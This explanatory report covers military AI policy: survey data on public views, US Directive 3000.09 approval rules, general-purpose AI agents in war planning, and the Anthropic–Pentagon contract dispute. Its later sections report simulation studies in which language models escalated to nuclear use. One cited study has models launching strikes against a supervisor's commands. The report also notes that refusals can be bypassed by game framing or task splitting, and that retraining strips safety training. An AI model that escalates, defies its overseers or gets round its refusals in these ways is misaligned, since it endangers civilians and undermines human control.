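In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 adults about military AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and each group ranged from giving advice to acting alone. The table shows the simple average of the nine countries' mean ratings.

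| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | 5.27 (finding supply routes in satellite images) | 5.15 (recommending evacuation routes) | 5.10 (drones that disrupt communications) |
| Lethal | 5.05 (identifying targets for air strikes) | 4.92 (suggesting attack options during combat) | 4.51 (a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention) |

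The autonomous lethal system received the lowest rating in every country, from 3.89 in the United Kingdom to 5.06 in Taiwan. Only the British average was below 4, the middle of the scale. Moving from a human in the loop to full autonomy lowered the average rating by about 0.4 points for lethal uses and by less than 0.1 for other uses. The larger drop is clear but not dramatic, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary.

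The six uses differ in more than lethality and automation, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of removing the human. Describing the lethal system as defensive probably made it more acceptable. The same participants agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with national averages between 5.49 and 6.17 out of 7. Many people evidently accept that principle but still see some use for a system that violates it.

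Jungherr and colleagues then looked at which attitudes predicted support. For the six uses together, people who were one standard deviation more convinced of AI's benefits to society gave ratings 0.63 points higher. The figure for hawkishness, meaning willingness to accept military force, was 0.23, and for principled opposition to lethal autonomy it was close to zero (−0.02). For the autonomous lethal system alone, principled opposition predicted ratings 0.17 points lower (95% interval 0.13 to 0.21), while belief in AI's benefits predicted ratings 0.74 points higher. These associations do not show what caused anyone's opinion.

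About 12% of participants rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". People with stronger principled objections were more likely to be in this group, so the averages may slightly overstate support. The survey ended on 2 March 2026, two days after the Minab strike, and provides little evidence of how that strike affected opinion.

### What public opinion can establish

Sparrow gives public feeling a direct moral role in *Robots and Respect*. As Dean reconstructs his argument, societies partly decide by convention what counts as respect, for example in how they treat corpses. If most people feel that sending a robot to kill is profoundly disrespectful, ignoring that feeling is itself disrespectful.

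Dean doubts that the feeling is so widespread. Sparrow relied mainly on a 2013 survey in which 55% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. That survey did not collect their reasons. In a 2021 Human Rights Watch survey, 61% were opposed, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly 41% of all respondents, said such weapons would cross a moral line. The 2026 survey used different questions, so it cannot show whether opposition has fallen since.

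Dean also thinks public feeling carries limited weight. He imagines a country that begs its enemy not to use ammunition containing copper, which its people believe contaminates the soul. If other ammunition worked equally well, the enemy would have some reason to agree, even without sharing the belief. But if copper ammunition would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, those benefits would outweigh that reason. A plea to send only white soldiers would deserve no weight because it expresses racism.

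By this reasoning, public revulsion counts against autonomous weapons most when they offer no clear benefit to civilians, but it cannot prove that using them is wrong. People's views of these weapons can depend on beliefs that have little to do with whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill. In the survey, the best predictor of support for the autonomous lethal system was a belief in AI's general benefits.

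Public opinion is better evidence about legitimacy, meaning whether people accept the force their government uses on their behalf. Heyns argues that autonomous killing also affects the dignity of the people in whose name an army kills, and they are entitled to a say. A government that wants to remove humans from lethal decisions would have to persuade a public that is noticeably less comfortable with that step than with other military uses of AI. The survey did not cover Ukraine or other active war zones, so it does not show the views of the people most likely to face these weapons.

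## How United States approval rules rise with autonomy

In the United States, a few senior officials decide which weapons may select their own targets, and the public has little direct say. The officials act under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

### Which version is in force

The first version dates from November 2012 and the latest known update from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue another update.

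In early December, the 2023 text was still the latest known version. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton had treated its review procedure as current. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons on 2 December without mentioning a new directive. This does not prove that the Pentagon missed its deadline.

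Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. That seems unlikely, since Arms Control Today still described the requirement as established policy in its July/August issue.

The White House memorandum does not specify what the update should change. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a lighter review. It also calls for AI systems to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. If the new directive applied that definition strictly, the loitering munition's no-contact mode would not meet it, because nobody can monitor or correct the munition in flight. The Pentagon could argue that crews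 inspect the results afterwards and correct the next launch.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after one such incident. That would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident. This military argument for careful review holds even for someone who gives little weight to the ethical objections.

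### Duties that apply to every weapon

Much of the Department of Defense directive applies equally to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, although it excludes some systems, such as unarmed drones and cyber weapons. The armed services must test a weapon, review its legality, and protect it against tampering and hacking, with stronger protection where an unintended attack would do more harm. They must also certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and teach commanders what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do when an enemy interferes with it.

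Combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct American operations around the world, must also use each weapon in the way its makers tested and officials approved. If a weapon was exempt from senior review because it was semi-autonomous, they may not let anyone use it as an autonomous weapon or modify it into one without specific approval.

If officials approved only one mode for a weapon, its crew has no authority to switch to another. This rule partly addresses the problem of weapons that can change mode through a software setting, but it is hard to enforce because the directive does not specifically require weapons to record mode changes.

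### Two rounds of senior review

Autonomous weapons outside four exempt groups also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must approve each time, so any one of them can stop the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

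In major programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a weapon for production. In smaller programmes, it begins after an early design review. Engineers can therefore build and try out prototypes before any senior official has approved the idea.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon acquired it. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count, but a prototype that troops take into battle does. An American version of the Bakhmut test would probably have needed approval, even if its organisers called it an experiment, because the drones were attacking real enemies.

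The officials check the following points.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its training and its doctrine allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish attacks within the intended limits, or else break off or ask for instructions | No separate check |
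| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate check |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises both | Protections are in place, and someone is watching for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans match the possible consequences of an unintended attack | Results cover realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
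| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| Ethical principles for AI | Plans exist for meeting them | The intended use meets them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Full legal review complete |

The second round mostly requires proof of what was only a plan in the first. But two of the most important checks for an unsupervised weapon, on its limits of time and area and on the danger to bystanders, are named only in the first round. Under the directive, a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields needs both rounds, but a finished munition bought from a company or an ally might need only the second. Testers would still have to examine the munition's limits, but the three officials' list would not mention them. The next version of the directive could close this gap by repeating both checks in the second round.

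A working group helps the officials with each case. Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) reported that the group was new. It includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and planners from the Joint Staff, all government employees or serving military personnel. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the group's value would depend on who sat on it and how the Pentagon used it. The group has no reserved place for a specialist in civilian harm, though the policy office could send one.

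The update will also have to deal with the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Under a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027, with acquisition powers like those of an armed service. The 2023 text makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review, but the new command is not on that list. Unless the Pentagon adds it, the command, which has the strongest interest in fielding autonomous weapons quickly, could acquire them without a clear duty to submit them for review.

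### New versions and urgent waivers

Approval covers a weapon within a certain scope, and a modified version that falls substantially outside that scope must go through both rounds again. A semi-autonomous weapon that gains an autonomous mode also needs the full review, unless its new use is exempt. If the radio link failed, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition that Just Security describes, could keep chasing a target the operator had already selected, which is semi-autonomous behaviour. If an update let the munition look for another target after losing the first, it would become an autonomous weapon, although the crew might hardly notice the difference.

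The organisation that owns the weapon first judges whether it needs review, and may ask the working group for advice. If it decides that a weapon is exempt, Pentagon acquisition rules must require it to document the decision before development and again before fielding. The directive has no matching requirement for when the organisation decides that an earlier approval still covers an update. If the software changes often, the organisation may face that decision every few weeks, and when it is in a hurry it has an incentive to call each change minor.

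In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver removes the requirement to convince three officials from different offices that the weapon's testing, operator training and legal review are good enough, but all of that work must still be done. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver, so a weapon rushed into one campaign could stay in service for years.

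*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records an enacted provision on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive. Notification lets lawmakers ask questions about a waiver but not veto it.

### The four exemptions

The exemptions depend on more than the degree of autonomy.

| Exempt weapon | Human role | Target | Purpose |
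|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Operator selects the targets | People or equipment | Attack or defence |
| Local defence of people | Operator supervises and can halt an engagement | Equipment only | Intercepting sudden or massed attacks on bases, ships or vehicles with people in them |
| Defence of drones and robots | Operator supervises and can halt an engagement | Equipment only | Protecting deployed vehicles or vessels with no crew |
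| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon, such as a jammer | None needed | Equipment only | Attack or defence |

An autonomous weapon that targets people, such as a drone that hunts for them, always needs the extra review. So does a lethal autonomous weapon that nobody supervises, even if it attacks only equipment. A supervised lethal weapon can avoid the review only if it defends something, as a ship's gun does when it fires at incoming missiles. The Pentagon thus considers risk as well as autonomy when it decides which weapons need the review.

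The second exemption has a practical justification, because a missile may arrive too quickly for an operator to select it, and the crew will die if the defence responds too late. But restricting the targets to equipment does not keep people safe, because crewed aircraft are also equipment. A Patriot battery defending an occupied base would probably qualify for the exemption, although Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still need tests and legal review, but after accidents like those, a force would have good reason to request an outside review of how much its crews trust the software.

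The third exemption, for weapons that defend drones and robots, is harder to justify. The 2023 update added it, and Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. Weapons that defend people are exempt only for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but this exemption has no such condition. An army could therefore have more freedom to use autonomous force to save a robot than to save a truck full of soldiers. The directive contains no reason for the difference, and an army could usually accept losing a robot while waiting for an operator to decide.

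### The loitering munition in the approval process

The armoured-vehicle munition from the earlier examples has three modes, so it needs both rounds of review before anyone may use it autonomously. Its manufacturer could also sell versions with fewer modes or a different purpose.

| Version | Purpose | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Operator picks each target | Attacking armoured vehicles | No |
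| Operator can also use the veto mode | Attacking armoured vehicles | Yes, because the autonomous mode is offensive |
| Operator can also use the veto mode | Only protecting robot supply trucks from enemy vehicles | Probably not, under the third exemption |
| All three modes | Either purpose | Yes, because one mode has no supervision |

The second version needs six approvals and the third may need none, even if the two machines are identical, because the armed services say they intend to use them differently. If a commander later sent the third version to hunt tanks, that use would require specific approval.

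The approval requirements increase sharply only once, when software begins to select targets. After that, the same officials review the munition against the same checklist, whether its operator can veto an attack or has no contact with it at all. But the checklist becomes harder to satisfy as autonomy increases. If the operator has a veto, the manufacturer has to show that the operator has time to notice a mistake and stop the attack, which would be difficult if one person supervised ten munitions. If there is no contact, the manufacturer has to show that a commander's decisions before launch are enough by themselves. Officials who take the checklist seriously should demand much stronger evidence for the second claim, but the directive leaves that decision to them.

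The rules may be too lax for weapons below the threshold for senior review. The munition needs no senior review as long as an operator picks each vehicle, even if the operator picks one every 15 seconds. A manufacturer can also avoid months of paperwork by leaving out the autonomous modes and adding software that proposes targets faster. The Pentagon could address this by requiring review when a semi-autonomous weapon proposes more than a certain number of targets per operator.

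### Who decides what is appropriate

The first item on both checklists, appropriate human judgment, has no formal definition. The United States says this is deliberate. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's function, its operating environment, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

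There is a good case for a flexible standard, because a ship's missile defence and a strike in a city need different kinds of control. But it gives little protection unless officials have to explain how they applied it. Courts can use words like "reasonable" because they publish their decisions, so later judges and lawyers can compare cases.

The Pentagon publishes very little about its senior reviews. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop found that the department still disclosed little. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons officials have reviewed, whether they have refused any, or what they accepted as appropriate.

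According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and the publication knows of no reports that it does. However, the directive sets out how to get such weapons approved rather than prohibiting them. The Pentagon has not directly denied using any, and it reportedly has projects that could eventually produce them, such as Project Whiplash, which is developing autonomous armed jet skis.

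Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive reflected a serious effort to set policies and procedures, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers. Greater openness would let outsiders judge whether the procedure works, though it would not satisfy critics who want a ban. The Pentagon could publish short summaries that omit a weapon's name and technical details but give its type of target, its setting, the human role and the reasons for approval or refusal.

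### The Senate draft for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of this policy into law. It finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026, five days after the presidential memorandum. According to Arms Control Today, the relevant sections largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. The sections also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer trace this requirement to a provision from Senator Mark Kelly in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

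The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end its operation, and fail-safes must let them take manual control. The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data, and the force must keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.

Applied literally, the list would rule out the munition's no-contact mode. An operator cannot supervise a munition that sends back no signal, and a fail-safe that hands over manual control is useless if the link has failed. A more lenient reading would count a timer as a way of ending an operation and the choice of search area as supervision. Officials would probably be tempted to read the list that way, since the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Congress could settle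 the question by specifying what a weapon must do when it loses contact. The 2012 directive did this for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, barring them from selecting new targets after losing their link. The 2023 text dropped that sentence and relies on its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon for the same result.

The requirement for records is clearer and perhaps more valuable. If the munition recorded why it had classed a bus as a troop carrier, investigators could work out whether the target profile, the sensor or the commander's instructions were at fault. The draft's repository of failures and near misses would let another unit learn of the mistake before repeating it. Both depend on recovering data from a weapon that destroys itself.

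The draft would also write the existing review into law, so that only Congress could repeal it. A defense secretary can currently weaken the review by signing a new directive, and the president has already ordered a rewrite.

The Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons may not become law. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted after the committee stage that negotiations over the bill were under way, and there was no sign by early December 2026 that the provisions had been enacted.

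### Britain and Australia

British and Australian policy relies less on a single approval. Britain's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance, so the statement doesn't automatically exclude the no-contact mode. Unlike the American policy, it doesn't list signatories or exemptions. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added more detailed rules for managing AI risks throughout a project.

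In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described its "system of control". Checks run from the legal framework and weapon design, through testing, training and mission orders, to an evaluation after use. Autonomy does not trigger a separate procedure, so a manufacturer gains less by keeping its product just inside the semi-autonomous category. The drawback is that responsibility for refusing a dangerous weapon is spread over many stages, whereas the American procedure names the officials who must approve a weapon.

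A treaty also obliges Britain and Australia, unlike the United States, to review the legality of new weapons.

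## General-purpose AI models in military use

The Pentagon's senior review applies to weapons, and a general-purpose AI model is not a weapon. Such a model is usually a large language model trained on a vast range of text. Users can ask it to summarise intelligence reports, write code or draft a plan of attack. Developers can also run it as an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps and operates other software to do so.

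### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, unguided munitions such as ordinary shells, or systems that are not weapons, however autonomous they are. Each exclusion makes sense by itself, but together they can exempt a whole attack from the directive's requirement for approval by three senior officials. For example, an unarmed drone can find a target and pass its position to an artillery crew, who then fire shells at something they cannot see. The attack would not need senior review even if the drone's software had picked the wrong target.

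AI agents are even harder to classify. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", a term from the company Scale AI for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and finds it unclear where they would fall in the Pentagon's categories. The classification depends largely on who gives the order to fire. An agent that proposes targets for an officer's approval is a decision-support system. If the agent could send the order to a missile launcher itself, the two together would arguably be an autonomous weapon. But separate offices may have bought the agent and the launcher, and neither may think it has a weapon to submit for review.

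Commanders who use such an agent must still comply with IHL, and the Pentagon's five AI principles still apply. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also orders standard testing methods for high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But the agent does not go through a review in which named officials must examine it and may refuse it.

### How an agent can shape an attack that a human approves

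In a hypothetical example, a commander asks an AI agent for a plan to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river at dawn. The agent searches thousands of reports and keeps the ones it classifies as relevant. It lists sixty possible targets, estimates the civilian harm from striking each one, and matches targets with aircraft. It then writes up three options and recommends destroying the bridge. An officer reads two pages and approves the plan.

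The officer can reject a bad option but will have trouble noticing a missing one. The agent may have left out a report that villagers cross the bridge at first light to reach their fields, or never considered blocking the road on the far side. The law requires planners to take feasible steps to choose the tactics that endanger civilians least, and such an omission may mean that no human ever sees the option the law required.

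Errors also build up over a long task. If each of twenty steps has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, about 18% of plans will contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). The operator of a loitering munition can compare the software's label with the video, but the officer's evidence has passed through the same agent that wrote the plan. An early mistake may therefore appear in the plan as a confident statement, with no other evidence that would lead the officer to doubt it.

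A headquarters could reduce this risk by having the agent list the reports and options it discarded, and by occasionally having a second team do the same task without the agent. Both take time, and the agent is used partly to save time.

### Cyber operations

An agent could most easily act without approval in cyber operations, where the weapon is also software. Nayak and colleagues define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that selects targets from a state-authorised set and chooses how to act against them, with no human approving each action.

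Software used as a weapon lacks some of the limits that make a physical weapon predictable. A munition runs out of fuel, but a program that copies itself can spread from an army's network to a power company's and keep working. Lawyers also disagree about whether disabling a computer system without physical damage counts as an "attack". If it does not, the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions may not fully apply.

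According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon under Article 36. They would require a review by a panel with at least one independent expert on AI governance, and require states to deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready. They would also require a legislature to authorise any such weapon that may act against civilian kinds of target. States would probably refuse to hand over full findings, because a cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that an adversary would fix if it learned of it. A short statement of the kinds of target the reviewers approved would reveal much less.

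### Language models in simulated crises

An agent's advice also depends on tendencies its user may not know about. Researchers have tested language models for one of these, a tendency to escalate, by putting them in charge of countries in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which one model at a time ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination, or 150 in all. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's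 use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of theirs, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

Those models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, then secretly chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

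Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

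GPT-5.2 reached tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the stories may explain part of the change. The samples are also small. Claude never reached all-out war in its 14 appearances, but even if those were independent, that would rule out only rates above 19% with 95% confidence.

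In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on a single decision in a crisis. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning, so a strike was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs of that version and in none of the Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to write all of its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt produced a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

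The results of the largest study are less alarming. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had eight models choose among fixed responses to 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They changed the country and added sentences that raised the pressure to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

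| Study | Size | Task | Nuclear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 150 simulations | Run eight countries for 14 turns | Up to about 0.2% of actions with safety training, about 7% without |
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Lead one side against another model | Tactical use in 64% to 86% of appearances, one deliberate all-out war |
| Touchent | 9 models, about 3,200 decisions | Advise a country that wins if it launches | Launches in 0% to 100% of English runs, depending on model and situation |
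| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, 380,560 answers | Choose from a short list of responses | Use in under 2% of crisis answers, threats in 8% to 22% |

GPT-5.2 was tested in the three newer studies, and its behavior depended heavily on the game. It launched in every one of Touchent's English runs, never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games, and almost never used nuclear weapons in the multiple-choice test. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, made victory certain if it launched, and mentioned no civilians. The multiple-choice test offered nothing to win. None of these rates can therefore be used to estimate how often a model would recommend a strike to a real general.

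None of the newer studies compared its models with people doing the same task. Payne cites earlier work in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but the experts were also making their choices in a game. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and software, which could make it behave differently from the model alone.

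The models' sensitivity to wording is a more reliable finding, because it appears in many studies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute between allies. All eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion, and reminders of norms strongly reduced escalation. Answers can also change when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues ran each crisis prompt five times and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

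An officer who asks a model a question only once cannot tell whether it would answer differently the next time. An officer can also keep asking in order to get a particular answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). A staff that uses these models for advice should therefore ask several times, vary the wording, and report all of the answers to the commander.

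### Human control of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. In the United States, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would turn this commitment into law by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

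The draft does not cover the choice of nuclear targets. Arms Control Today reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to choose them in a separate bill on 2 June 2026, but the committee left it out. A president could therefore make the launch decision personally while choosing from a list of targets drawn up by software, much as the officer in the river example chose from three options.

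A rule about launches also doesn't cover the advice given before a launch decision. The models in the multiple-choice test recommended nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, and in Payne's games such moves usually failed to make the other side back down. Bad advice about a threat could create a crisis in which a human has to decide whether to launch.

Instructions alone are also an unreliable safeguard because models may not follow them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. A state can prevent this by not connecting the model to the launch system. It is much harder to keep models from influencing the warnings and assessments that reach the person in charge.

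### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits on military use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

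*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic refused. Amodei did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he argued that today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" to run them and cannot exercise the judgement of trained troops. He said the company had offered to work on reliability with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. The statement contains no error rates or test results, so readers had to take the technical claim largely on trust. He also argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

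Hours before Amodei published his statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on social media that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Common Dreams. The best explanation for why the Pentagon still insisted on removing limits on these uses concerns who decides. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, points to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. For example, a ship's captain should not have to wonder during a missile attack whether a company counts the ship's defences as fully autonomous.

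Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But the company did not trust the Pentagon's proposed compromise. It told Fortune (2026) that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

The Pentagon and Anthropic could use similar words to mean different things. When a crew launches the loitering munition in no-contact mode, humans choose the area and the moment, so the Pentagon could say that humans are involved. Under Anthropic's definition, the munition would be fully autonomous because software selects and attacks the targets. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have affected the plan to destroy the bridge, as long as an officer approved it. According to Amodei's statement, the military was already using Claude for purposes that included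 operational planning and cyber operations.

### The government's measures and the courts

The government responded on 27 February and 3 March. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

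Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. A ban on a product and an order to supply it are opposite remedies, even though a department can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and set aside one designation in August, after describing the government's record as "slim". The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

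On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that having Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law. According to Krumins (2026), the court in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* considered balancing the risks of new technology to be the secretary's responsibility. The judges did not have to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to run a weapon.

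Anthropic's argument about reliability may have worked against it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Other companies' large models are unpredictable too, so that concern is a reason for caution with all of them. It does little to explain why the Pentagon should exclude the one supplier that had asked for more caution. A more specific reason for excluding Anthropic is distrust of a supplier that might restrict its product.

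On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, and the designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

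### What a contract can enforce

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If officials followed Hegseth's order, all eight companies accepted some form of lawful-use term. The exact contract wording matters because Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law.

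| Possible wording | Could the model run the munition's no-contact mode? | Effect if the Pentagon loosens its directive |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Yes, if IHL and other laws allow the attack | None, since the contract never depended on the directive |
| Any lawful use that follows Pentagon policy | Yes, after senior review | The contract allows more |
| Lawful use, but no fully autonomous weapons | No | None, since the limit is separate |

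A promise to follow Pentagon policy goes further than a promise to follow the law, but the Pentagon can change that policy without asking the supplier. Only the third wording, which is close to what Anthropic wanted, lets a company set its own limit.

To enforce that limit, the company would have to detect violations. Staff without a security clearance cannot read what soldiers type on a classified network. Even an engineer with clearance might see only fragments, such as a request to sort pictures of vehicles and another to rank a list, with no sign that a drone will act on the answers.

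The company could instead train the model to refuse. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, would not answer a direct question about whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. A military user could get the same result without the game framing by dividing the work into harmless-looking steps. Rivera and colleagues also warn that users who can retrain a model can remove its safety training fairly easily.

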